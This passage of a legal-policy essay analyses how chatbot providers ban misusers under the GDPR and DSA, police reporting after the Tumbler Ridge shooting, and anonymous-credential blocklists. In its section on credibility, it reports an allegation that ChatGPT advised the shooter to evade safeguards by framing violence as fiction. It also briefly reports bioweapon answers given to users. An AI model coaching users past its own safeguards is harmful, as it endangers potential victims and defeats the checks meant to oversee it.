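At present, a company may refuse a request or charge a fee for it if it can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Under the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, using the right of access for purposes other than protecting one's data would count as abuse, and companies could more easily prove that a request is excessive.

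That could hurt the biologist, who wants her file mainly to get her account back. In *FT* (2023), the CJEU held that a patient could demand his medical records without giving a reason, even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist.

The Council of the EU's May 2026 draft appears to drop both of those changes. A company would have to demonstrate abusive intent. The draft's examples include provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation, offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, and sending large numbers of near-identical requests solely to cause harm. Repeated requests might indicate abuse but would not automatically be excessive.

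One example is broader than the others because it covers requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". A provider might cite it against a banned user who is suing, but looking for evidence does not by itself harm a court case. The draft would help more against the collector if he sent a test question every week and then asked for his file to see whether the classifier had flagged the question. It would do little against someone who makes one polite request from each of 50 accounts.

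### Can a user correct an inference?

Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The Article 29 Working Party considered that this covers a profile or score as well as the data behind it. But it gave the example of a patient whom a surgery's computer places in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The prediction is not necessarily inaccurate if he never gets the disease, because it was only that he was more likely than others to get it. He may still add a statement, for instance with the results of a better medical test.

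In *Nowak*, the CJEU said that a candidate cannot use data protection law to correct wrong exam answers afterwards, but could have a right to correction if someone had mixed up the scripts or wrongly recorded the examiner's comments.

The biologist's right to correct her record depends on the kind of mistake. If a colleague wrote one of the flagged messages on her computer, attributing it to her is a factual error. Correcting it would leave her with two flags, and the ban would no longer be justified under the provider's own rule. An entry saying "User is developing a weapon" would also be false, and she could have it corrected. "Classifier flagged this as weapons-related" is accurate even if the classifier was wrong, but the provider should add that a reviewer found ordinary research.

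A risk score is the hardest part of a flagged user's file to correct. If her score is 0.94, she cannot prove that it should have been 0.12. She can show that the software used wrong inputs or ignored ten earlier reviews that cleared her, and ask the provider to recalculate the score. If the provider refuses, she can at least ask it to add her statement to the file, but that would help only if reviewers see the statement next to the score.

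### Asking a person to reconsider

When a company relies on the contract exception, Article 22(3) gives the user the right to have a person intervene, to express her view and to contest the decision. The reviewer should ask whether the biologist was preparing to harm anyone. The software correctly counted three flags, so a reviewer who checks only the count will confirm the ban.

The biologist could send a letter from her employer and a short description of the project. The provider should not demand unpublished research if the letter is enough, and it should delete the evidence once it no longer needs it.

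On its current help page about account restrictions, OpenAI asks users who appeal a closure to include relevant information about their activity and explain why the closure was a mistake. Users can explain the mistake only if they know what OpenAI objected to. OpenAI refers them to the closure notice for the reason, but does not say on the page how specific that reason will be. In its DSA report for 2024, OpenAI described a system that tracks each account's policy violations and automatically sends warnings. It said that people typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to a ban, and that a human agent handled appeals.

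The GDPR's one-month deadline also applies to requests under Article 22. That is a long wait for a freelance developer whose product has stopped working. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* warned users that replies were taking longer than normal because of a recent launch. The provider could reduce the harm by hearing the user's side before imposing a permanent ban.

If the appeal fails, the biologist can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of data protection law. The researcher blocked through another company's product is worse off, because a successful appeal achieves little if OpenAI cannot unblock her identifier.

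### Which Digital Services Act rights reach a chatbot?

The DSA's complaint rights depend on the kind of service a company runs. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at users' request. If a hosting service closes an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must explain which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision.

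The other three articles apply only to online platforms, meaning hosting services that also make users' information available to the public. Small companies are generally exempt. Article 20 requires a free complaint system that stays open for at least six months after the decision, and platforms may not rely on software alone to decide complaints. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind either side.

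Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, but a failed appeal alone does not justify this.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million such users in the six months to the end of September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based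 on the search feature and leaves open whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately.

The designation therefore does not give the biologist a right to complain about a ban. Articles 17, 20, 21 and 23 depend on whether a service hosts information or spreads it to the public, and being a large search engine does not determine either.

Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because users implicitly ask it to store their prompts so they can continue conversations later. They discuss the opposing view of Hacker and colleagues, who point out that the model, not the user, produces the text. That objection is stronger for the model's answers than for users' prompts, which are usually what a misuse ban concerns. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that private chats do not reach the public, but they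 consider custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can configure and publish, similar to content on a platform.

| What the provider acts against | Reasons (Article 17) | Complaints, outside body and repeat abuse (Articles 20, 21 and 23) |
|---|---|---|
| An account, because of stored private chats | Probably applies | Probably do not apply |
| A custom chatbot that the user has published | Applies | Probably apply, unless the company is small |
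| A prompt that the service does not store | Doubtful | Do not apply |

A single ban can affect both private and published content. If the biologist had published a custom chatbot for her students, closing her account over private chats would also remove the chatbot, and she could argue that Article 20 covers the ban.

In its DSA report for 2025, OpenAI accepts that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but it doesn't list them. Users may find it harder to get an outside body to hear their dispute. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one that handles disputes over suspended accounts, but only for six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and none is a chatbot. Complaints on other services often succeed. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports Commission figures showing that companies overturned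 30% of 165 million contested moderation decisions.

In September 2025 the EDPB published draft guidelines on how the DSA and the GDPR fit together, and it adopted a final version on 17 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on Guidelines 3/2025*. Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR* explains that, under the draft, suspending an account without human involvement may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, in which case the provider needs one of that article's exceptions as well as the safeguards. A DSA complaint system therefore cannot make up for a missing exception. But the provider can run one appeal process for both laws if a qualified person decides each case and users have six months to apply.

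### A model notice

The provider could have sent the biologist this notice instead of its one-line email. The example assumes that the contract exception applies and that the provider is a hosting service.

| Notice | Rule it answers |
|---|---|
| We permanently closed your account on 3 March 2027. | DSA Article 17: the measure and its duration |
| Our terms forbid using the chatbot to develop biological weapons (section 4). | DSA Article 17: the rule applied |
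| On 4, 15 and 26 February, you asked about producing a toxin. Our software linked these conversations and treated them as possible weapons work. | DSA Article 17: the facts; GDPR Article 15(1)(h): the logic |
| Questions about safe storage alone would not have led to this decision. | GDPR Article 15(1)(h), as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |
| Software found the conversations and closed the account. No person reviewed the decision first. | DSA Article 17: automated means; GDPR Articles 13 and 14: automated decisions |
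| Reply by 3 September 2027 to have a qualified person review the ban. Tell us why you asked these questions. The reviewer can restore your account. | GDPR Article 22(3); DSA Article 20 if it applies |
| You can request your messages, flags, scores and reviewers' notes, and ask us to correct or complete them. | GDPR Articles 15 and 16 |
| We will keep the three conversations until the appeal period or any appeal ends. We will review the ban itself on 3 March 2029. | GDPR Articles 13 and 14: storage period |
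| You can also complain to your data protection authority or go to court. | GDPR Articles 77 and 79; DSA Article 17: ways to challenge the decision |

The GDPR does not require the provider to put all of this in one message. It could explain only when she asks and put the storage periods in its privacy policy. But she would then have to request her file and perhaps wait a month before she could write a useful appeal.

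If the ban concerned a published chatbot, the notice would also have to mention the outside dispute bodies under Article 21. The provider could tell the collector the subject and period of his questions instead of listing each date, because the full list would show him which questions the software had missed. If he challenged the omission, the provider would have to show the list to the authority or a court.

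## When may a provider give a risk profile to the police or another company?

The hypothetical provider can restore the biologist's account if it bans her wrongly, but it cannot undo the consequences of also telling the police that she may be making a biological weapon. Officers may search her laboratory, and her employer will probably hear about it. However, staying silent about a real attacker can lead to deaths, and people in one Canadian town believe this happened there.

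### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers to check whether it had broken the rules and decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report the user to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for reporting required.

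The monitoring worked up to that point, since software found the account and a person assessed it. The dispute is about what OpenAI should have done next. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), British Columbia's lawsuit against the company alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that OpenAI's leaders refused. No court has tested this allegation.

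She got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising repeat offenders did not detect. The company discovered the account only after the police had released her name.

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would report the June 2025 account. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the software's thresholds for detecting violence.

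According to Global News, OpenAI had updated the criteria "several months ago", so the change apparently came before the shooting. Looser criteria help with old cases only if someone reopens them. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said that OpenAI would recheck cases it had already flagged and report them where necessary. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this. OpenAI would need the old conversations to recheck these cases, which is a fairly good reason to keep the ones in which a reviewer found a threat of violence.

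### Imminent and credible

OpenAI now says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This requires OpenAI to judge how soon the harm might happen and how strong the evidence for it is.

Credibility is hard to judge from text alone. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). A reviewer who sees only messages framed this way could easily think the user is writing a novel.

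The imminence test suits a user who writes that he will attack someone tonight, but the collector may be months away from having a weapon. By the time the danger is imminent, he may no longer need the chatbot, so the provider would see nothing new.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users had asked how to make biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step instructions. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities. Many of these users may have been curious or testing the model, and the summary does not give the number that OpenAI's staff considered dangerous. Still, if even a few seemed serious, an imminence test would be a poor reason not to report them.

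Providers seem to contact the police more readily about hacking. When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 campaign that used Claude Code, it said it had notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Those attacks had already begun and had identifiable victims.

### The Canadian proceedings

Survivors, witnesses and the province are suing OpenAI for negligence. The company has asked the court in California to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

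On 3 December 2026, a federal judge there ordered that Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Conversations with advice on making weapons or explosives stay sealed for now. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge called this a "vague reference" and noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest.

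OpenAI failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. The law lets a company voluntarily give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. OpenAI's use of the word "imminent" may reflect this exception. If the law doesn't cover chatbots, it doesn't prevent OpenAI from reporting a threat that isn't imminent.

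British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating OpenAI. The commissioner's office first asked the company for information about its policies and its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to provide the information. In October, the office announced that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

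This investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal data in its answers, and whether that use is appropriate given that the answers might influence someone's behaviour. It may not settle when a provider should call the police. An earlier joint investigation by federal and provincial privacy authorities is less relevant to that question. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta announced in May that the joint investigation had found that the initial development of ChatGPT broke Canadian privacy laws (*Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report*, 2026).

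Canada's federal privacy law did not generally prevent a report. It lets a company tell the authorities, without the user's consent, about information that it reasonably believes relates to a past or imminent crime. A separate exception covers emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security. Neither provision requires the company to report.

### A duty to publish the threshold

After the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police, according to The Logic. Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, would require operators of large chatbot services to publish "the criteria and processes, if any" that they use to decide whether to notify the police, according to the text in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*. The clause concerns content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that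 someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill would not set rules on when operators must contact the police.

The words "if any" suggest that a company could comply by stating that it has no criteria. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) says the company would also have to publish how often it notifies the police. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* adds that a new regulator could issue guidance on when services should notify the police.

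The bill would impose a firmer duty on the chatbot's behaviour. If a user says he intends to kill himself or seriously harm someone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct him to a crisis service with a person available to talk. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* describes this duty as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. The duty would give a frightened or angry user someone to talk to without involving the police, but it would not stop an attacker who ignores the referral.

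The bill was not yet law in late September. In October, the justice minister tabled Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights. The statement lists protection against unreasonable searches by the state among the rights the bill engages.

### What EU law allows

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU refused to treat helping the police as Meta's own legitimate interest. In principle, the same applies to other private companies. But processing data to help the police may be lawful if it is objectively necessary to comply with a legal obligation.

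A provider therefore should not justify its risk profiles by saying that the police might find them useful. But the ruling does not necessarily prevent it from reporting a threat it discovers while protecting its own service. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company has a legitimate interest in pointing out a possible crime and sending the authorities the relevant data in an individual case. The ruling and the preamble are compatible if the court's remark concerns gathering data for the police and the preamble concerns reporting what a company has already found. On that reading, the provider may report the collector but may not send the police a weekly list of its 1,000 highest scores.

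The vital interests ground could also cover a report about an imminent attack. According to the preamble, a company should use this ground to protect someone other than the user only if it clearly has no other legal ground. In the EU, it may have another ground, because the law may require it to make the report.

### The duty to report threats to life

Article 18 of the DSA applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which country that is, it can inform the authorities where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

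Article 18 covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are "likely to take place". It does not mention imminence, so a company that applied OpenAI's published threshold literally could fail to make a report that EU law requires. If Van Rootselaar had lived in France and OpenAI's reviewers had recommended calling the police, as British Columbia alleges they did, the company would have had trouble arguing that it had no suspicion.

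| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | OpenAI chooses to report |
| Canada's federal privacy law | Reasonable belief that someone has committed or is about to commit a crime, or an emergency | The company may report |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | The company sets its own criteria | The company must publish any criteria and its number of reports |
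| DSA Article 18 | Suspicion of a past, current or likely crime that threatens life or safety | A hosting service must report |

The duty covers small hosting services as well as large ones. It would cover stored private chats if Lorente and Gardhouse are right that ChatGPT hosts them, but probably not prompts that a service never stores. The Decoder's remark that OpenAI had no legal duty to report the bioweapons cases may therefore be wrong for any users in the EU. However, a question about poisons does not by itself show that a crime is likely, since a student or crime writer may have asked it.

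Article 18 also does not cover all "serious misuse". It would not normally cover malware for stealing passwords, but it might cover ransomware aimed at a hospital's intensive care unit. It does not cover the suicidal teacher, since nobody suspects a crime. To send him an ambulance without his consent, the provider would have to meet the stricter vital interests test for health data.

The DSA does not require a service to search for threats. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor users, and according to the preamble, the Act is not a legal basis for profiling them to identify possible crimes. A provider must report the threats it finds, but it needs another legal basis for monitoring users to find them.

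It is unclear when a provider "becomes aware". A score of 0.94 hardly amounts to a suspicion if most users with that score are innocent. But if a reviewer reads the conversations and concludes that an attack is likely, that is clearly a suspicion. The provider should therefore have a person read the conversations of high-scoring users quickly, because after three weeks it may be too late for the police to act.

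If the provider reports the collector, it should send the linked questions, their dates, its reasons for finding them suspicious, and what it knows about his identity and location. It should leave out his conversations about his divorce. It should not send the score without an explanation, because an officer may take 0.94 to mean that he is 94% likely to be a terrorist. Article 18 requires the report, so it probably also supplies the legal authority needed under the GDPR to pass on criminal offence data.

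If the police ask first, the provider should normally insist on a legally binding order. Under the EU's e-evidence regulation, which was due to apply from August 2026, authorities in one member state can order a service in another to hand over users' data. A judge must approve an order for the content of messages. The service usually has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Whether the regulation covers a chatbot may depend on whether storing users' data is a defining part of the service.

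### Warning another company

If the provider bans him, the collector can continue with another company's model. Warning that company could stop him. The CJEU's remark about police work is less of an obstacle to such a warning, because the GDPR also recognises the legitimate interests of third parties, and the other company has an interest in protecting its own model.

Companies can exchange three kinds of information. The first is a description of a technique, such as the wording of a prompt that defeats safeguards or the code of a piece of malware. The second is a user's identifier, such as an email address or payment card number. The third is a judgment about a user, such as "banned for weapons research" or a risk score of 0.94.

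Descriptions of misuse techniques reveal the least about users and may still help another company improve its classifier. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Companies can describe most of these without naming anyone. Social media companies have gone further to protect children by exchanging signals, such as the email addresses and usernames of suspected abusers, through a programme called Lantern. A signal is meant to prompt the recipient's own investigation and does not count as proof.

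The company that sends a profile is normally the controller for the disclosure, and the company that receives it is the controller for what it does with the information. If they set up a common database and decide together what it is for and how it works, they are joint controllers and must agree on who handles users' requests, but users can exercise their rights against any of them. The body that runs the database may also be responsible. In *IAB Europe* (2024), the CJEU held that an advertising association could be a joint controller because of the rules it set for its members, even without direct access to the data.

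### How one mistake becomes two

Suppose the invented provider bans the biologist by mistake and sends her email address to a second company, labelled "weapons". The second company raises her risk score, examines her chats more closely and flags a question about toxin storage that it would otherwise have ignored. It reports this flag to the first company, whose reviewer concludes that two companies have independently found her dangerous.

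The reviewer could overestimate the chance of misuse about a hundredfold. In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, only 0.9% of accounts with one flag belonged to misusers. A second flag would raise this to about 90% if innocent users were wrongly flagged at random. But if the second company flagged the biologist only because of the first company's warning, its flag adds no evidence, and the chance that the biologist is a misuser is still 0.9%.

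A user may win her appeal against the company that shared her risk profile and still be locked out by the company that received it. Article 19 of the GDPR partly addresses this by requiring a company that corrects or erases data to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If she asks, the company must also tell her who the recipients are. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that people who request their data can normally learn the recipients' names. But by then the second company has its own flag on her, which she has to contest separately.

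Companies can prevent much of this by sharing only cases that a person has confirmed, along with the reason, the date and an expiry date. Each signal should also identify the company it came from, and the recipient should not send it back as new evidence. The recipient needs to review the user's activity on its own service before banning them. If it just copies the ban, the sender's signal could itself become a restricted automated decision, as SCHUFA's credit score did.

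### Should providers report more people?

Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument for telling the police at a lower threshold, and OpenAI has accepted that its old threshold was too high in that case. People who plan attacks do not always describe them to a chatbot in full. The police may also know things that the provider doesn't, such as earlier complaints about the user or whether he owns guns, so a conversation that seems ambiguous to the provider's reviewer could alarm a local officer.

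A looser threshold for reporting users to the police can harm innocent people. Suppose a strict threshold leads to 50 reports a year, five of them about people planning an attack, and a looser one leads to 1,000 reports, eight of them about people planning an attack. With the looser threshold, the provider reports three more attackers and 947 more innocent people. Preventing three attacks might well justify the extra reports if a trained officer carefully checked each one, but would justify them less easily if armed police turned up at the home of someone in a mental health crisis.

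Geist (2026) warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that low reporting thresholds could expose users to police investigations "or worse", and that the same standard would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. Geist, a law professor who wrote soon after the shooting, accepts that reporting would have been better in hindsight, but he would still judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. That seems too generous if the process set the wrong threshold.

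Reporting could also drive away people who need help. The teacher might tell a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts because he is not ready to tell a person. Someone else may be frightened by violent thoughts he does not want to act on. If they expect the police to read what they write, they may keep quiet, and the chatbot can't direct them to a doctor or helpline. It is uncertain how large this effect would be, but most of the people affected would never have hurt anyone else.

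Routine reporting would also let the police benefit from surveillance that they could not lawfully carry out. In the passenger data case, the CJEU allowed the state to screen all passengers only if it limited the data, the crimes and the storage period. A provider that analysed all its users' conversations and forwarded every high score would give the police similar results without those limits. A legal duty backed by large fines could lead providers to do this, because they would risk a penalty for missing an attacker but usually not for reporting an innocent user.

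For the gravest threats, it would make sense to drop the requirement that a threat be imminent but still require it to be credible. A reviewer with relevant expertise could then refer the collector to a specialist police unit that has time to investigate, and the provider would reserve emergency calls for attacks that may happen within hours. A reviewer who understood the biologist's work would not report her under either rule.

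Publishing the number of reports, as Geist and Bill C-34 both favour, would not show whether such a threshold works. A provider that reported 1,000 users could have found eight attackers or none. The police would have to tell the provider at least how many of its reports led them to a real threat, and the provider could then raise or lower the threshold.

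## Can a provider ban repeat misusers without knowing who they are?

To keep the collector out after a ban, the hypothetical provider has so far needed to store something that identifies him, such as a hashed email address. Cryptographers have found ways to enforce a ban without storing an identifier. Each user's device must prove that the user is not on the provider's blocklist, and the collector's device cannot do this once he has been added to the list. The provider never learns his name or which of its other conversations were his.

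### A signature on a number the issuer has not seen

The cryptographer David Chaum proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s. *Anonymous credentials* (A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, 2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, compares them to the wristbands that a club gives adults at the door. The bartender sees only the wristband, not the identity card that the guest showed the doorman.

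A digital wristband needs more care because anyone can copy a file. If every user had the same one, a single leaked copy could let in any number of people. Chaum's method therefore gives each token its own number, but hides that number from the issuer, the body that hands out the tokens:

1. The biologist's device picks a long random number and disguises it.
2. The issuer checks who she is, for example from a payment or an identity card, and signs the disguised number.
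3. Her device removes the disguise and now holds a valid signature on a number that the issuer has never seen.
4. When she opens the chatbot, her device sends the number and the signature. The provider checks that the signature is genuine and that nobody has used the number before.

With a blind signature, the issuer knows that it gave a user a token, and the provider knows that someone used a valid one. They cannot tell from the tokens which user it was, even if they compare records or are the same company.

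### Tokens that limit volume

Privacy Pass, the most widely used system of this kind, follows these four steps almost exactly. A token proves only that its holder obtained one. According to the second part of Green's series *Anonymous credentials*, on the blog A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, Apple, Google and Cloudflare all use Privacy Pass, and billions of people probably rely on it every day without knowing.

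An AI provider could give each user 100 tokens a day and require one per message. This would slow down someone who tries thousands of wordings to get past the model's safeguards, but it would hardly affect someone who collects information by asking a few questions a week. The tokens also contain no record of the user's past messages. If one message turns out to be abusive, the provider cannot cancel the sender's other tokens, because it does not know which ones they are.

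Even a daily limit requires more than basic tokens. IETF's *Rate-Limited Tokens* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body, notes that basic tokens cannot limit a particular user because nothing links that user's repeated requests for tokens. The issuer can count the tokens it gives each account, or it can use a credential with a built-in limit, which a newer draft, IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (2026), describes.

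Green describes one way to limit each user to 100 messages a day. For each message, the user's device computes a serial number from a secret key, the date and a counter that may take only 100 values, and proves that it did so correctly. The 101st message of the day has to repeat a serial number, which the provider notices. The next day's numbers are all new, and the provider cannot tell which ones belong to the same person.

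Timing can undermine this anonymity. If a device fetches a token at the moment it needs one, a company that both issues and accepts tokens might match the request to the token's use. Green thinks this matching would probably be hard at Cloudflare, which handles hundreds of thousands of transactions per second. The hypothetical provider would handle only about 116 sessions per second if each of its 10 million users opened one a day, so devices should collect their tokens well in advance.

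### A blocklist without names

*Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (Tsang, Au and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that lets a service ban an anonymous user for something the service discovers later. Earlier systems either relied on a third party who could unmask people or punished only narrowly defined offences, such as spending the same digital coin twice. Neither approach suits AI misuse, which a reviewer usually has to judge.

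In the BLAC system, a user registers once and receives a credential tied to a number that only she knows. In each session, her device uses this number and a random value to make a new tag, and the provider stores the tag with its record of the session. If the provider later decides the session was abusive, it adds the tag to its blocklist.

From then on, anyone who opens a session first receives the list. Their device must prove that it holds a valid credential, that its secret produced the new session's tag, and that the same secret produced none of the tags on the list. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the provider verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

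As a toy example with small numbers, suppose the collector's secret is 5 and the biologist's is 6. A tag pairs a random base with the remainder left when that base, raised to the power of the secret, is divided by 23. In one session the collector's base is 2. Since 2^5 is 32, which leaves a remainder of 9, his tag is (2, 9). In another session his base is 3. Since 3^5 is 243, which leaves 13, his tag is (3, 13).

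The provider puts (2, 9) on its list. The biologist's device calculates 2^6 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. This does not match the 9 on the list, so she can prove that the tag is not hers. The collector's device gets 9 again, so he cannot prove this. With numbers this small, the provider could try every possible secret. The numbers used in practice are far too large for that, and the provider cannot even tell that tags like (2, 9) and (3, 13) came from the same person.

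The provider can end a ban after a week or a month by removing the tag. A later version, *BLAC* (Tsang, Au and colleagues, 2008), lets a service exclude people only after it has judged them to have misbehaved a chosen number of times, so a single mistaken verdict would not lock the biologist out.

### How much computing does it take?

In the 2007 system, the work for each session grows in proportion to the length of the blocklist. With 1,600 entries, a user's computer needed 2.85 seconds and the server 1.68 seconds, and they exchanged 432 kilobytes. Computers are much faster now, but the amount of data would still be a problem. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and a blocklist that long would require about 3 gigabytes per session.

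*SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) shortened the proofs. The user's device divides the blocklist into chunks, proves once for each chunk that the user is not in it, and keeps these proofs. For each session, it combines them into one short proof. With a blocklist of 4 million entries, the user sends about 130 kilobytes, compared with 549 megabytes under the older method. The provider can also accept credentials from several issuers without learning which one a user registered with.

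The device must redo a chunk whenever the provider changes it. On an eight-core desktop, this took up to 200 seconds for 12,000 new entries. If a provider added 63,000 bans a day, Anthropic's recent average, each user's computer would need up to about 17 minutes a day to keep up. A new user's computer would need up to two days to work through half a year of bans. These estimates are probably too high, because people who now open fake accounts in bulk would need a separate credential for each.

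Lifting even one ban also forces all the remaining users to produce new proofs, and *ShadowBlock* (2025) criticises the design for this. An AI provider that corrected its mistakes would lift bans often. Anthropic, for example, overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in six months.

*zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) avoids the long list by storing the account record on the user's device. The record can contain a reputation score, a usage limit and whether the user is banned. Each session gives the provider a callback, which lets it change the record later without knowing whose it is. The user cannot ignore the change, because her device must prove that it recently checked for callbacks, for example within the past day, and applied them before she can open another session.

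The amount of computation on the user's device depends mainly on how many of the user's own sessions still await a verdict, and very little on how many other people the provider has banned. The device usually took less than a second to produce a proof that also handles one callback. The server took 2.8 milliseconds to check a proof and could handle 268 requests per second, more than twice the hypothetical provider's average of 116.

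| | BLAC | SNARKBlock | zk-promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it added | Bans based on a service's own judgement, without anyone who can unmask users | Long blocklists and a choice of issuers | Scores, temporary bans and other later changes |
| Work for the user | 2.85 seconds with 1,600 entries | Up to 200 seconds per 12,000 new entries, plus a proof for each session | Usually under a second with one callback |
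| Work for the server | 1.68 seconds with 1,600 entries | At least 35 checks per second with 16.8 million entries | 2.8 milliseconds per check |
| Data exchanged | 432 kilobytes with 1,600 entries | About 130 kilobytes with 4 million entries | Under 1 kilobyte |

BLAC was tested on a desktop computer of its time and the other two systems on much newer machines, so the differences in speed are partly due to the hardware.

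With zk-promises, a provider could maintain the expiring score described earlier without seeing it. Callbacks would raise the score, and the user's device would lower it over time. To continue, the user would have to prove that the score was below the threshold. But the provider could not have a person review a user's flagged sessions together, because it would not know which sessions belonged to the same user.

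### What the provider can no longer connect

Anonymous credentials hide who is writing, but the provider still receives every conversation. Its classifier can block an openly dangerous request as it does now, and the provider can ban whoever sent it.

The collector is much harder to catch, because the provider cannot read his questions together without knowing that one person asked them. An anonymous blocklist would therefore let the provider enforce bans against people it has caught, but would rule out the history-based detectors that work best against collectors.

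Investigations would also be harder. A reviewer who found an alarming conversation could not look up what else the user had asked. A report to the police would contain that conversation but might not contain a name. The provider also could not keep users' old conversations under an account, since reopening one would link two sessions. The user's own device would have to store them.

Several companies could share a blocklist without exchanging email addresses. BLAC uses the service's name to calculate each tag, so a tag works only on that service's list. Tsang and colleagues explain that leaving out the name would let other services use the tag too. But a company that turned someone away because of a borrowed tag would learn that this person had used the other service. It also could not check the person's conversations on its own service before deciding whether to copy the ban.

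### The writing can identify the writer

Someone who discusses her laboratory, her colleagues and an unpublished experiment may be easy to recognise without an account name. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) quotes research in which AI agents identified people who had posted anonymously online from among tens of thousands of candidates. A model could infer from a handful of comments where someone lived and what they did, and then search for them on the web.

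In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) treated the newest quarter of a set of real conversations with AI models as anonymous and tried to match them to users' older ones by comparing numerical summaries of the text. They correctly linked at least one conversation for about 50–75% of the users of coding tools and up to 10% of ordinary chatbot users. At the same setting, they wrongly matched 10% of the people who had no older conversations in the data. Rewriting the prompts to hide names and personal style made almost no difference.

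The coding result comes from only about 30 identifiable users, and older comparison data made matching harder. The provider still has to promise not to attempt such matching, because the cryptography does not prevent it.

If the chatbot results held for the hypothetical provider, this technique would recognise at most about 10 of 100 banned misusers who return, and would wrongly match about a million other users. It is therefore far too unreliable to enforce a ban, although people's writing still reveals enough to threaten their privacy.

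The provider would also have to avoid recognising people by other means. Shih and colleagues assume that users hide their internet addresses and avoid leaving other technical fingerprints, for instance by using the Tor browser.

### One person, one credential

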